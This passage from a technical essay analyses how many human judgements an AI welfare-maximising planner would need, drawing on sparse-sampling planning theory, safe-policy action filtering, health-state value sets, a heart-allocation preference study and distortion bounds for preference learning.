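No algorithm can avoid the exponential growth without further assumptions. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which only one randomly chosen end point carries a reward. To apply their argument here, suppose welfare is always 0 unless the AI follows one particular sequence of 22 choices, which leads to a welfare of 1 in every later year. Following that sequence is worth 0.9²¹ × 10, or about 1.09, so an AI that misses it falls short by more than the tolerance. There are 10²² possible sequences,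 and nothing before the last choice indicates which is right, so a planner that can only query a simulator must try a large share of them. That is far fewer than 10^754 states, but still a million billion for every person in the country.

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to save effort when the world is less hostile:

- **Thinner sampling at deeper levels.** Discounting makes errors there matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, but even the square root of 10^754 has 378 digits.
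- **Merging identical states.** If only a few states can arise, the tree never grows wider than that number. With a full description of 10 million people's lives, two sampled states would almost never be identical. A coarse description would produce more matches but leave out things that people care about.
- **Better values at the bottom.** The planner can use an estimate of later welfare there instead of zero. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) writes the algorithm with such a term. A good estimate allows a shallower tree, but someone first has to estimate the welfare of a society's whole future.

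*Monte Carlo *-Minimax Search* (2013) describes a later algorithm that chooses where to sample next based on the results so far, and another that prunes branches once it can rule them out. With a fixed panel, both create a statistical problem because the panel's answers would influence which states it judges next. The original planner draws its states without using the panel's answers, and the earlier formula for many states does not cover sampling that depends on them.

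*Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) reuses sampled states across different branches, so the tree becomes a graph. Its guarantees depend polynomially rather than exponentially on the planning horizon. They require, among other conditions, that the distributions of next states overlap enough for a state sampled from one to be informative about another. The algorithm matched or outperformed tree-based planners in three continuous-control benchmarks and handled long horizons in a physical simulation. In such benchmarks, a computer can calculate any state's reward from a formula, whereas a government would have to ask people. Nobody knows whether tax policies satisfy the overlap condition.

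### A step in the proof

The theorem's argument about the panel needs a small repair. Lemma 5 bounds the chance that the panel's welfare estimate is badly wrong for one state. The proof also applies this bound to the average error over all the states that could follow an action, but the bound does not automatically hold for that average. Suppose every possible panel is wrong by exactly the permitted amount in most states and by much more in a few, and these few states differ from panel to panel. Each state then has only a small chance of a large error, yet the average error exceeds the limit for every panel.

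For average welfare, the conclusion is still correct. Each person's expected utility over the states that may follow the action is a single number between the lowest and highest possible utility. The panel's average of these numbers is a sample average, so the Hoeffding-Serfling inequality applies to it directly.

This shortcut does not work for other values of q, because the power mean of expected utilities differs from the expected power mean. In the village example, the road scored 0.50 or 0.45 under the worst-off rule, depending on the order of the steps. One solution is to apply Lemma 5 only to the K states that the panel judges for an action, and add up their chances of error. The AI draws those states without regard to the panel's answers, so the lemma holds for each of them. Adding these chances multiplies the chance of a bad panel estimate by K, but in the running example the formula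 for K leaves enough slack to absorb the increase. The slack also covers an error later in the proof, where K appears in place of C.

### How accurate the world model must be

So far the world model has been perfect. The theorem measures a real model's inaccuracy by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities,

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}$$

where p̂ is the model's probability and an integral replaces the sum if the states form a continuum. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. For every state and action, it must satisfy

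$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)<\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}{8\,\Delta U^2}$$

In the running example the limit is 0.000000125. If the true probability that the hospital plan shortens waiting lists is 0.6, and this is the only uncertainty, the model's estimate must be within about 0.00025 of the true value. The government would need about 15 million comparable cases to estimate a probability that precisely from past frequencies with 95% confidence.

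The divergence must be below the limit, because at the limit model error uses up the whole tolerance and leaves β at zero. If the divergence is a quarter of the limit, model error halves β and K more than quadruples.

A larger tolerance does not help much. Long-run welfare lies between 0 and 10, so a guarantee with a tolerance of 10 rules nothing out. Even at that tolerance, the limit is 0.0000125, which allows the hospital probability to be off by about 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. If the model's error is larger, the theorem gives no guarantee.

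This condition is stricter than necessary. It relies on Lemma 6, which bounds how much a model's error can distort an expected value, and that bound is twice as large as it needs to be. Correcting it would allow four times the divergence. More importantly, the divergence also counts errors about things that affect nobody's welfare. A model that is wrong about the colour of next year's buses could fail the condition and still rank the plans correctly.

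Berdoz and Wattenhofer see the world model as the main practical obstacle. Measuring its accuracy exactly requires knowing the true probabilities, so they suggest using a cautious estimate. They also doubt that such policies could be the primary tool for social decisions, because the policies would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

### Planning one step ahead

The requirements are strict mainly because the government looks far ahead. If it cares only about next year, then γ = 0 and welfare lies between 0 and 1. For a tolerance of 0.2 with 95% confidence, the accuracy condition is then a divergence below 0.005, which allows the model's probability of shorter waiting lists to be wrong by almost 0.05.

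With a perfect model, β is 0.025. For a tree of one level, the proof's formula then gives a panel of about 9,900 assessors and about 4,900 states for each of the ten plans. Every assessor judges every state, so the government needs about 490 million answers. At a minute per state, each assessor would work full-time for about five months on a single decision.

Most of those answers barely improve the estimate. Asking the same 9,900 people about more states reduces only the error from the states, and asking more people about the same states reduces only the error from the people.

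### One answer per person

For average welfare there is a much cheaper design, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer do not consider. Each person judges one randomly drawn predicted state. The number of answers follows directly from Hoeffding's inequality:

1. For each plan, draw m people at random from the population. For each person, draw a new predicted state from the world model and ask for that person's utility in it.
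2. The expected value of one answer, over the random choice of both person and state, is the plan's expected average welfare. In the village, the clinic has ten equally likely pairs of a person and a state, and their average utility is 0.60, which is the clinic's exact expected welfare.
3. The chance that the average of m answers is wrong by 0.1 or more is at most 2 exp(−2m × 0.1²). For ten plans, the total chance is at most ten times that. Setting this total to 0.05 gives m = ln(400)/0.02, or 300.
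4. If all ten estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, the plan with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 worse than the best plan.

The government therefore needs 3,000 answers instead of 490 million. As with the earlier panel sizes, this assumes that everyone drawn responds truthfully and that their utilities are comparable.

Different people judge different plans in this design, so one plan may get more respondents who always answer high. The calculation allows for this, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of answers within the range. The government could instead ask 300 people to judge ten states each, one per plan. This takes the same 3,000 answers and about ten minutes per person, and a person's constant tendency to answer high or low would not affect the ranking.

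Greater precision is still costly. With ten plans, separating two as close as the clinic and the road takes about 48,000 answers.

The design fails for other welfare functions because one answer contains no information about inequality within a state. The power mean of a single utility is that utility, whatever q is, so averaging the answers always estimates average welfare. Under the worst-off rule, the clinic's estimate would be close to 0.60 when its true value is 0.20. Transforming the answers doesn't solve the problem. Under the geometric mean, averaging the logarithms of all the answers and converting back would give the clinic 0.52 instead of the correct 0.53, because this method also penalises differences between states. The government therefore has to ask several people about the same state, and the number needed depends on q and the lowest possible utility.

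The design also fails for planning several years ahead, even at q = 1. The value of a later state is the value of the best action there, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions are equally good, and half the people give each a utility of 1 while the other half give it 0. Both actions are then worth 0.5. If one randomly chosen person judges each action, the higher of the two answers is 1 three times out of four, so the state's estimated value averages 0.75. To avoid this, the AI needs many answers about each action in each later state, and the tree grows as before.

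### Comparing whole programmes

The problem with later choices disappears if the government settles them in advance. A programme could be a rule such as "raise the land tax by one point a year unless unemployment exceeds 8%". For a fixed programme π, average welfare and a starting state s,

$$\mathcal W^{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[W_1(s_{T+1})\big],\qquad P(T=t)=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$$

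The AI can therefore pick a year at random, with a probability of 0.1 for next year, 0.09 for the year after and so on. It then simulates the programme up to that year and asks one person to judge the resulting state. If the world model is perfect, about 12,000 answers are enough to choose among ten programmes with a long-run tolerance of 1 out of 10, by the same use of Hoeffding's inequality. The planner needed about 10^754 states for the same tolerance.

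This saving is possible because the government seeks only a programme nearly as good as the best of the ten. All ten may be poor, whereas Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition compares the AI with every possible policy. Kearns and colleagues also describe their related work on finding a nearly optimal strategy within a restricted class. If the class is not too complex, the time required again does not depend on the number of states. If its strategies also vary smoothly with a set of parameters, each step of the search takes time proportional to the horizon.

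### Safe policies

Because near-optimal planning is so demanding, Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose a weaker standard that applies to any AI, including one whose workings nobody understands. Another system, such as a language model, proposes actions, and the planner only blocks the dangerous ones. A policy is safe at level ω if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it might take leads to next states from which the best attainable long-run welfare is at least ω on average. An action that makes everyone happy next year but ruins every later year would fail.

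An action's true value is next year's welfare plus γ times the best welfare attainable afterwards. If next year's welfare is as high as it could possibly be, U_max, the action is safe when its value is at least γω + U_max. The planner's estimate may be wrong, so the check adds a margin α and allows an action only if

$$\hat Q(s,a)\ge\gamma\omega+U_{\max}+\alpha$$

The margin covers errors from the world model, the panel, the sampled states and the limited depth of the tree. Using U_max makes the check cautious even without a margin. Suppose ω is 5 in the running example. An action that gives a welfare of 0.5 next year and allows 5.2 afterwards meets the definition of safe, but its value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.18. The threshold is at least 5.5, so the check blocks the action.

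If the world model is inaccurate enough, the margin becomes so large that the safe policy refuses every action, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge. No value can exceed 10, so with ω = 5 the margin must be below 4.5 for any action to pass. The part of the margin due to the model reaches 4.5 by itself at a divergence of about 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about 0.02 in the hospital probability. That divergence is about 8,000 times what near-optimal planning allows at a tolerance of 1, but it is still a strict limit for a model of a national economy.

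Lowering the standard from near-optimal to safe does not make the planner usable, because too many states must still be judged. The theorem on safe policies holds for any K, C, H and n, but small values increase the margin. With ω = 5 and a perfect model, the check blocks every action if the tree has fewer than 15 levels, even in a world where welfare is always 1. By the theorem's formula, allowing at least one action requires judging more than 10^100 states.

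After blocking some actions, the AI has to rescale the other system's probabilities for the rest, and the published formula for this appears to contain a slip. Suppose the other system chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the check blocks the third. The formula divides the two remaining probabilities by one minus their total, which is 0.2, and gives 2.5 and 1.5, both too large to be probabilities. Dividing by their total, 0.8, gives 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1. This does not affect the safety proof, which depends only on which actions remain possible.

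The definition of safety also allows actions that risk permanent ruin, because it averages over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state from which the best attainable welfare is 6, and with probability 0.1 to a state from which it is 0. The average is 5.4, so the action counts as safe at ω = 5.

If the check blocks every action, the AI stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer argue that the society is then very probably not in a destructive state, but the previous action guaranteed good prospects only on average. Stopping also has consequences. A government that adopts none of its ten budgets still has to pay for hospitals, and nobody has asked the panel to judge the states that follow from having no budget.

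## Assumptions that let few answers cover many states

The 3,000 answers that let a government choose among this year's ten plans can help with next year's plans only if people's utilities follow a pattern. Without a pattern, Carla could assign 0.8 to the fully staffed clinic and any utility to a new school.

### Why "more is better" is not enough

Suppose a state consists of scores on d objectives, such as health, income and safety, and assume only that a person's utility never falls when a score rises. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that this assumption is too weak to keep the number of answers small. Even with just two people whose utilities are always 0 or 1, any procedure that finds the state with the highest total utility with probability at least 2/3 needs communication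 that grows exponentially with d in the worst case.

The proof shows that finding the best state is at least as hard as finding a common item on two long lists:

1. The squares of a state's scores must add up to 1, which acts like a budget. Consider the packages that divide the budget equally among half of the objectives and leave nothing for the others. There are 20 such packages for 6 objectives, 184,756 for 20 and about 138 billion for 40.
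2. Every package beats every other on some objective. Liking one therefore implies nothing about liking another, and each person can give a utility of 1 to any list of packages. All other states within the budget get 0.
3. Total utility reaches 2 only at a package that is on both lists. By a standard result in computer science, deciding whether two lists share an item takes communication proportional to the number of possible items.

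A comparison has three possible answers, including a tie, so it conveys less than two bits. The number of comparisons therefore has to grow exponentially too.

Utilities that jump from 0 to 1 break Berdoz and Wattenhofer's rule against sudden jumps. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp doesn't avoid the bound, because both people still reach full utility only at a package on both lists. The bound doesn't rule out needing fewer answers when a society has simpler preferences, or when utility changes gently and the procedure accepts a nearly optimal state.

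### Smoothness

One way to limit the steepness is to require, for any two states s and s′,

$$|u_i(s)-u_i(s')|\le L\,\rho(s,s')$$

where ρ is the distance between the states and L is the fastest rate at which utility can change. One answer then gives limits for every state nearby. Suppose each state has features that run from 0 to 1, the distance is the largest difference in any feature, and L is 1. If a person judges the state at the centre of a cube with sides of 0.1, the AI knows their utility to within 0.05 everywhere in the cube. Covering all states takes 100 answers per person with two features and a million with six. Smoothness permits preferences of almost any shape, but the cost is still exponential.

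The assumption that people value similar states similarly fails at thresholds. A ten-centimetre difference in a river's highest level may matter little, but it can matter a great deal if the top of the flood wall lies between the two levels. Someone also has to choose how to measure the distance between states. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that stops near-identical chatbot responses from distorting a reward model, provided that preferences are smooth, and they point out that its guarantee holds only relative to the chosen distance. For states of a society, choosing a distance involves judging which differences matter to people.

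### Weighted sums of features

Smoothness still lets every combination of features have its own value. A much stronger assumption is that each feature contributes separately:

$$u_i(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_{ij}\,f_{ij}(s)$$

Here f_ij(s) is the state's score on the j-th feature that person i cares about, and w_ij is that feature's weight. If the features are known, six well-chosen numerical answers determine six weights, and therefore the person's utility in every state.

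Each comparison gives less information, but the number needed is still modest. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that learning a person's weights on d features to within ε takes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons, because there are about (1/ε)^(d−1) distinguishable sets of weights and each question has only three possible answers. An earlier algorithm comes close to that limit. Doubling the number of features therefore roughly doubles the number of questions, whereas under the smoothness assumption it would square that number.

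The formula fails when features work only in combination. Suppose Ana has a utility of 0.5 with neither a clinic nor a doctor, 0.5 with an empty clinic, 0.5 with a doctor who has nowhere to work, and 0.9 with both. A weighted sum (plus a constant) that fits the first three states predicts 0.5 for the fourth. Adding a feature for "clinic with a doctor" fixes this, but someone has to know to add it, and the number of possible combinations again grows exponentially.

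### The same features for everyone

If all people care about the same features and differ only in their weights, average welfare becomes very simple:

$$u_i(s)=w_i\cdot\phi(s),\qquad W_1(s)=\bar w\cdot\phi(s)$$

Here φ(s) is the common list of features and w̄ is the average of everyone's weights. If the society has chosen the average, the AI no longer needs any individual's utility function. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on a formula of this kind.

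The list of features may be incomplete. If the features describe the village as a whole, they include average income and the length of the clinic's queue but not Eva's tax bill, which mainly determines her utility. The features could instead describe each person's own situation, such as "your income after tax", but then the AI has to predict 10 million situations for every state.

### One reward model for everyone

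The strongest assumption is that everyone has the same function, u_i(s) = r(s). Everyone's answers then help train the same model, which is how developers usually train chatbots from human feedback. If people disagree, the fitted model still gives each state one score, and the training method determines whose preferences prevail.

Halpern and colleagues find that, with unlimited data and an unconstrained score for every option, the standard method produces a model that ranks options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative, so it depends on which alternatives are in the pool. In the village, three people prefer the clinic and two prefer the road, so the clinic ranks first when these are the only two options. Suppose the AI also generates a road with a slightly worse surface, which everyone ranks just below the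 original road. The clinic wins 60% of its comparisons against each road. The original road wins 40% against the clinic and 100% against the worse road, or 70% on average, so it moves into first place even though nobody's opinion of the clinic or the original road has changed.

The method whose guarantee depends on distance reduces this effect by giving less weight to options in crowded regions. A different problem arises when the reward must be a weighted sum of features. With a broad class of training methods, the trained model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This happens because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others better may mean getting the unanimous one wrong. Averaging people's own weights cannot produce this reversal, because if every person's weighted sum is higher for one state, the average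 of those sums is too.

### One comparison per person

Learning everyone's weights seems to require many questions per person, which is one attraction of a single model. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show that a government can estimate the average weights with just one comparison from each person. They treat the weights as a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, or geometrically as an arrow of length 1. The method has three steps:

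1. For each person, draw a random direction q, which is a random mixture of the features. Show the person two states whose features differ in exactly that direction, and ask which is better.
2. If the person prefers the first state, record q. Otherwise record zero.
3. Average the records of all T people and divide by a known constant c_d, which is about 0.17 for six features.

In symbols, with a_i equal to 1 if person i prefers the first state and 0 otherwise,

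$$\hat{w}=\frac{1}{c_d\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_i\,q_i$$

This works because a person says yes to a direction exactly when it lies within 90 degrees of their weight vector. The directions they say yes to are spread evenly around that vector, so the components perpendicular to it cancel and the average points along it. Averaging over people then gives w̄.

The number of people needed is on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/δ), where d is the number of features, ε is the permitted error, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With six features, about 7,000 people reduce the typical error to 0.05. The result applies to average welfare in every state the features can describe, including states nobody has seen.

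One comparison per person gives no reliable information about inequality. Suppose half of one country strongly favours nuclear power, half strongly opposes it, and nobody cares about roads. In another country, roads divide people in the same way and nobody cares about nuclear power. In both countries, every comparison splits 50 to 50 and every plan has the same average utility. But building a reactor leaves half the people much worse off than the other half in the first country and makes no difference in the second. If each person answers only once, their answers can't distinguish the two countries, however many people respond.

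Asking each person a second question solves this. In the first country, people who prefer one pro-nuclear state to its alternative will usually prefer another as well, and these pairs of answers show where opinion divides. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to recover the full distribution of weights. A single graded question, such as whether the person strongly prefers one state, is also enough under almost any definition of "strongly".

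The number of people needed depends on how much of the distribution of weights the welfare function uses. Moments, which are averages of products of weights, summarise this distribution. The first moment is w̄, and the second describes how widely the weights vary and which ones vary together. With these two moments, the government can maximise average utility minus a penalty for its spread. By the paper's bound, halving the error in that measure takes about 16 times as many people.

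The geometric mean needs more moments. For utilities between 0.01 and 1, the published error bound requires 13 moments to get within about 5% of welfare (after correcting an inverted ratio in the theorem's statement). If the lowest utility is 0.1, four moments are enough. But even with six features, the guarantee for estimating a fourth moment from two comparisons per person involves a factor of 7^14, or about 680 billion.

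The method also makes two strong assumptions. The first is that someone can construct states that differ in any direction, including mixtures that no policy would ever produce. The second is that everybody cares equally strongly overall, because the method gives every arrow the same length. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 has the same weakness.

### The heart transplantation study

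Zilberstein and colleagues ask fewer people many more questions about the American system for allocating donor hearts, and learn each person's weights separately. They ask about results of the whole system, whereas earlier consultations asked which patient should come first, or whether blood type matters more than distance. This makes their study one of the closest existing cases to judging predicted states.

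Six objectives describe each result: life years gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for people from poor areas and for people who are biologically hard to match, and the distance hearts travel. In one comparison, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and 0.7 more life years per heart, but 95 fewer transplants, with 55 fewer for people from poor areas. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

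The algorithm chooses each question in light of the earlier answers:

1. For up to 30 questions, it keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far. Each new question cuts through the middle of that set, so either answer rules out a large part.
2. If too much uncertainty remains, it lists profiles that represent all possible weights to within a set tolerance, which here means millions of them. It has the person sort a small random sample through comparisons, works out which other profiles can no longer be the person's favourite, and deletes them. It repeats this until few enough remain to compare directly.

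Only the second phase guarantees a limit on the expected number of questions. In simulations, the two phases together needed about as many questions as the near-optimal earlier algorithm and had 30% less error when answers were noisy.

The 26 participants who finished answered an average of 40 questions (range 17 to 74). Another 22 people gave up, after an average of eight questions. Each finisher then compared ten more random pairs, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". Most errors involved options of similar value. Accuracy rises to 91.2% if a prediction also counts as correct when the model scores the person's choice no more than 0.1 below the alternative. The researchers also tried language models that could use participants' explanations, but none did better than the weighted sum.

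On average, life years received a weight of 0.37 and waiting-list survival 0.28, while distance received only 0.04. The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average utility function and tested it on real donors and patients from April to December 2019, in simulation:

| | Current policy | Most life years first | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
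| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Share of best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The gain over the current policy is large, but little of it depends on the survey. Giving each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain, without considering the other five objectives, already reaches 0.92. The study also scores its policy with the utility function the policy was trained to maximise, and nobody outside the group of 26 judged the results.

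The group came from academic communities, and more than half its members have doctorates. Their weights also reflect their views about how a system should treat patients, most of whom are other people. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer's welfare function requires assessments of how good each state would be for the assessor personally.

### Value sets for health states

For decades, health economists have used a small number of answers to value many health states. The EQ-5D questionnaire describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, the original version has three levels of severity for each, which makes 243 possible states, and the newer one has five levels, for 3,125 states. A national value set assigns every state a utility, where 1 is perfect health, 0 is as bad as death, and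 negative values mean a state is worse than death.

Under the standard protocol for the five-level version, about 1,000 members of the public each value ten states by time trade-off in an interview. If six years in perfect health seem as good as ten years in some state, that state is worth 0.6. Together the participants value 86 states, less than 3% of the total. Each participant also compares seven pairs of states. Some studies are smaller. *Factors associated with health state valuations* reports on 301 Jordanian adults, recruited with quotas for region, gender and age and interviewed by video for a value set of the three-level version.

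A regression then fills in the rest. In its simplest form, each problem reduces the value by a fixed amount:

$$v(s)=1-\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_{j,\ell_j(s)}$$

Here ℓ_j(s) is the level of severity on dimension j. Since "no problems" costs nothing, 20 numbers determine the values of all 3,125 states.

The classic example is the British value set in Paul Dolan's *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997), which covers all 243 three-level states using about 3,000 people's valuations of 42 of them. For someone with no problems in walking or self-care, some problems with usual activities, moderate pain and extreme anxiety, the model starts from 1, the value of full health. It subtracts 0.036, 0.123 and 0.236 for the three problems, 0.081 for being in less than full health, and 0.269 because one problem is at the worst level, which leaves 0.255. The last deduction is needed because a severe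 problem changes how people judge the whole state, so adding up the separate problems is not enough. For the states people had valued, the model's predictions differed from the average answers by about 0.04.

Once a value set exists, nobody has to consult the public again. *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life* compared two lymphoma treatments, using German values to turn patients' questionnaire answers into utilities between −0.661 and 1. More countries are still producing value sets, most recently Nigeria in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* (Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues, 2026).

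England's experience shows the risk of relying on the regression. In 2018, researchers published a five-level value set based on 996 people. Hernández Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020) reviewed it and found serious problems with both the interview data and the statistical model. NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, did not adopt it, so analysts had to convert five-level answers into values based on the older version. *EQ-5D population norms for England* calls that conversion the former standard and compares the English set with a newer one for the whole United Kingdom.

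Critics also note that none of the five dimensions covers hearing, so a treatment that restores it may barely change a patient's score. A value set gives each state one number for a whole country, which is enough for an average but not for a welfare function that is sensitive to disagreement. It also assumes that the difference in value between death and perfect health is the same for everyone. If these problems arise with five questions about one person's health, a short list of features for an entire society will need much more testing.

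### Choosing which states to ask about

Value-set studies fix their states in advance, Ge and colleagues draw comparisons at random, and the heart study adapts its questions to each person. An AI can manage with fewer answers by asking only questions that could change its decision. Suppose a person's utility is a weighted average of health and jobs, and earlier answers put the weight on health between 0.5 and 0.8. Plan A scores 0.8 on health and 0.3 on jobs, while plan B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A is at least as good as B for every weight in that range, so the AI can choose A over B without asking more about the weight.

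In general, the AI can calculate each plan's maximum regret, the most utility the person could lose by getting that plan instead of the best one:

$$\mathrm{MR}(x)=\max_{w}\Big[\max_{y}\,w\cdot y-w\cdot x\Big]$$

where w ranges over the weights that fit the answers so far and y over the available plans. Questions can stop when some plan's regret is small enough. But as Zilberstein and colleagues point out, a low regret for one set of plans does not carry over to another. If a plan C appears with scores of 0.7 and 0.5, it beats A when the weight on health is below two thirds, and the AI has to ask again. Learning the weights accurately costs more at first but makes the answers reusable.

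When nobody has a list of features, the AI can let a world model construct the states. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues did this in *Learning Human Objectives by Synthesizing Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), with a method called ReQueST. They trained a model of how an environment changes and used it to generate imaginary sequences of events for a user to label, before the agent acted. The method looks for four kinds of sequence:

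- those on which several learned reward models disagree most,
- those with the highest predicted reward,
- those with the lowest predicted reward, and
- those least like anything the user has already labelled.

The sequences with the highest predicted reward matter most for an AI that searches for good plans, because they expose states that the model wrongly rates as excellent. Sequences with low predicted reward teach the model about disasters without causing any. The first tests used simulated users in a navigation task and a car-racing game. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz et al., 2022) repeated the approach with human contractors in a three-dimensional world where the agent had to collect objects. Unsafe behaviour fell to about a tenth of its level under standard reinforcement learning.

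ReQueST learns one reward function, so using it alone requires the strongest assumption again. Its questions also depend on earlier answers, so the simple formulas for panel size don't apply. A government could use adaptive questions to build a model of people's utilities and narrow thousands of possible plans down to ten. It could then draw new people and collect the 3,000 answers needed to choose among the ten plans by average welfare. That last step covers only one year ahead, but it works whatever form people's utilities take, so it would reveal a plan that seemed good only because the model was wrong.

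## Ratings, comparisons and trade-offs as forms of feedback

Each of the 3,000 answers needed to choose among ten plans could be a number, a choice between two states or a trade. The form of the question affects how much information an answer gives and whether people can gain by lying. For example, suppose Carla's utility is 0.8 in the predicted state with the fully staffed clinic and 0.6 in the one with the road and growing trade, on a scale where her worst possible state is 0 and her best is 1.

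| Question | Carla's honest answer | What it reveals | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is each state, from 0 to 1? | 0.8 and 0.6 | Both utilities | Equal steps, and similar use of the scale by everyone |
| Which state is better? | The clinic | Which utility is higher | Only that she can rank the two |
| What chance of your best state, with your worst otherwise, is as good as each state? | 80% and 60% | Both utilities | She judges gambles by expected utility |
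| How many years with the clinic, then your worst state, are as good as ten years with the road? | 7.5 | The ratio of the utilities | Every year counts equally |
| What would you pay to have the clinic instead of the road? | 2,000 | The difference, in money | Money is worth the same to everyone |
| Which projects would you fund from a fixed budget? | The clinic and a playground | Which package is worth most to her | She understands every project's effects |

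Choosing between two states is the easiest task. A rating takes little longer, but Carla has to turn a feeling into a number. Few people could name the 80% in the gamble outright, so an interviewer would offer one gamble after another and narrow the range. With four choices per state, the interviewer can estimate Carla's utility to within about 0.03. She also has to imagine the best and worst states a whole village could be in, which is harder than imagining perfect health or death, which health surveys use as fixed points. The question about years has the same problem. The money question needs only one answer, but Eva's answer would depend on her wealth as well as her preferences.

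In participatory value evaluation, a method developed in the Netherlands, respondents allocate a public budget instead of their own money. They see the costs and expected effects of several projects and choose a package that the budget covers. Suppose the village has 100 to spend, and the clinic costs 80, the road 50, street lights 30 and a playground 20. If Carla values every project, only two packages are worth considering: the clinic with the playground, or everything except the clinic. By choosing the clinic package, she shows that the clinic is worth more to her than the road and the lights together, assuming the projects' values add up. We learn more about the strength of her preference than if she had only chosen the clinic over the road, and Eva's wealth gives her no extra influence. However, Carla has to study four projects instead of two.

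In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân used the method to consult people about its energy policy. About 1,400 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving the matter to the market. The points show how strongly a person favours one option over another. But everyone gets 100 points, so someone who would hardly notice which option was chosen has as much influence as someone who would live beside wind turbines. The options were also policies rather than predicted states, so participants had to predict much of what would happen themselves.

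*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a participatory value evaluation to give each participant scores for how well the options serve certain values and weights for how much each value matters to that person. An algorithm then sorts people into groups that each agree on their own scores and weights. These agreements were closer to participants' own views than those from methods that seek a single agreement. Having several agreements does not help an AI that must adopt one budget for the whole country.

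### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose 100 people compare states X and Y. Fifty-one slightly prefer X, with utilities of 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y. The other 49 strongly prefer Y, with 0.9 for Y and 0.1 for X. Average utility is 0.70 in Y and 0.36 in X, but X wins a majority vote.

If the strengths are reversed, the 51 have 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y, and the 49 have 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y. The average is now about twice as high in X as in Y, but every person still gives the same answer. A rule that uses only these answers and names one winner must choose the same state both times, so it is badly wrong in one of the two cases.

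Distortion measures the worst such loss. If D describes the utilities in a population, ū_D(x) is the average utility of option x, and f is a rule that picks an option from people's answers, then

$$\operatorname{dist}(f)=\sup_{D}\frac{\max_x \bar u_D(x)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\bar u_D(f)\big]}$$

A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks an option with the highest average. Choosing X in the first case gives a ratio of almost 2. The ratio would have no upper limit if everyone's utility for X could be arbitrarily close to zero, so researchers usually assume that each person's utilities over the m options add up to 1. Even then, the distortion of the best deterministic rule that uses only rankings grows with m², as Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues explain in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019). Rules that pick partly at random can reduce this growth to roughly the square root of m. Going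 from ten options to a thousand therefore multiplies the worst-case ratio by about 10,000 for deterministic rules and by about 10 for partly random ones.

### Hesitation as information

In practice, people with weak preferences answer less consistently than people with strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model, on which the usual training methods rely, gives the chance that a person chooses x over y as

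$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where a higher β means less hesitation. With β = 5, each of the 51 people chooses X only 62% of the time, while each of the 49 chooses Y 98% of the time. Y then wins 67% of the comparisons, and the majority points to the better state.

Gölz and colleagues prove how far this effect can help. If each person answers one comparison and there are many options, every rule has a distortion of at least

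$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this distortion. It looks for a lottery over the options that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other lottery. Standard preference training, which fits one reward to everyone's comparisons, has a distortion of at most the square of this expression if nothing limits how far training can change the model.

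| β | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 0.1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

At β = 5, Nash learning therefore guarantees at least 39% of the best average utility. The proof has three steps:

1. The curve σ lies between straight lines. The share of people who choose x over y, minus one half, is therefore at most β(L ū(x) − ℓ ū(y)), where L is 1/4, the steepest slope of σ, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β.
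2. The Nash lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against every lottery, including the one with the highest average utility.
3. So L times the Nash lottery's average utility is at least ℓ times the best average. The ratio between the two averages is at most L/ℓ, which is the expression above.

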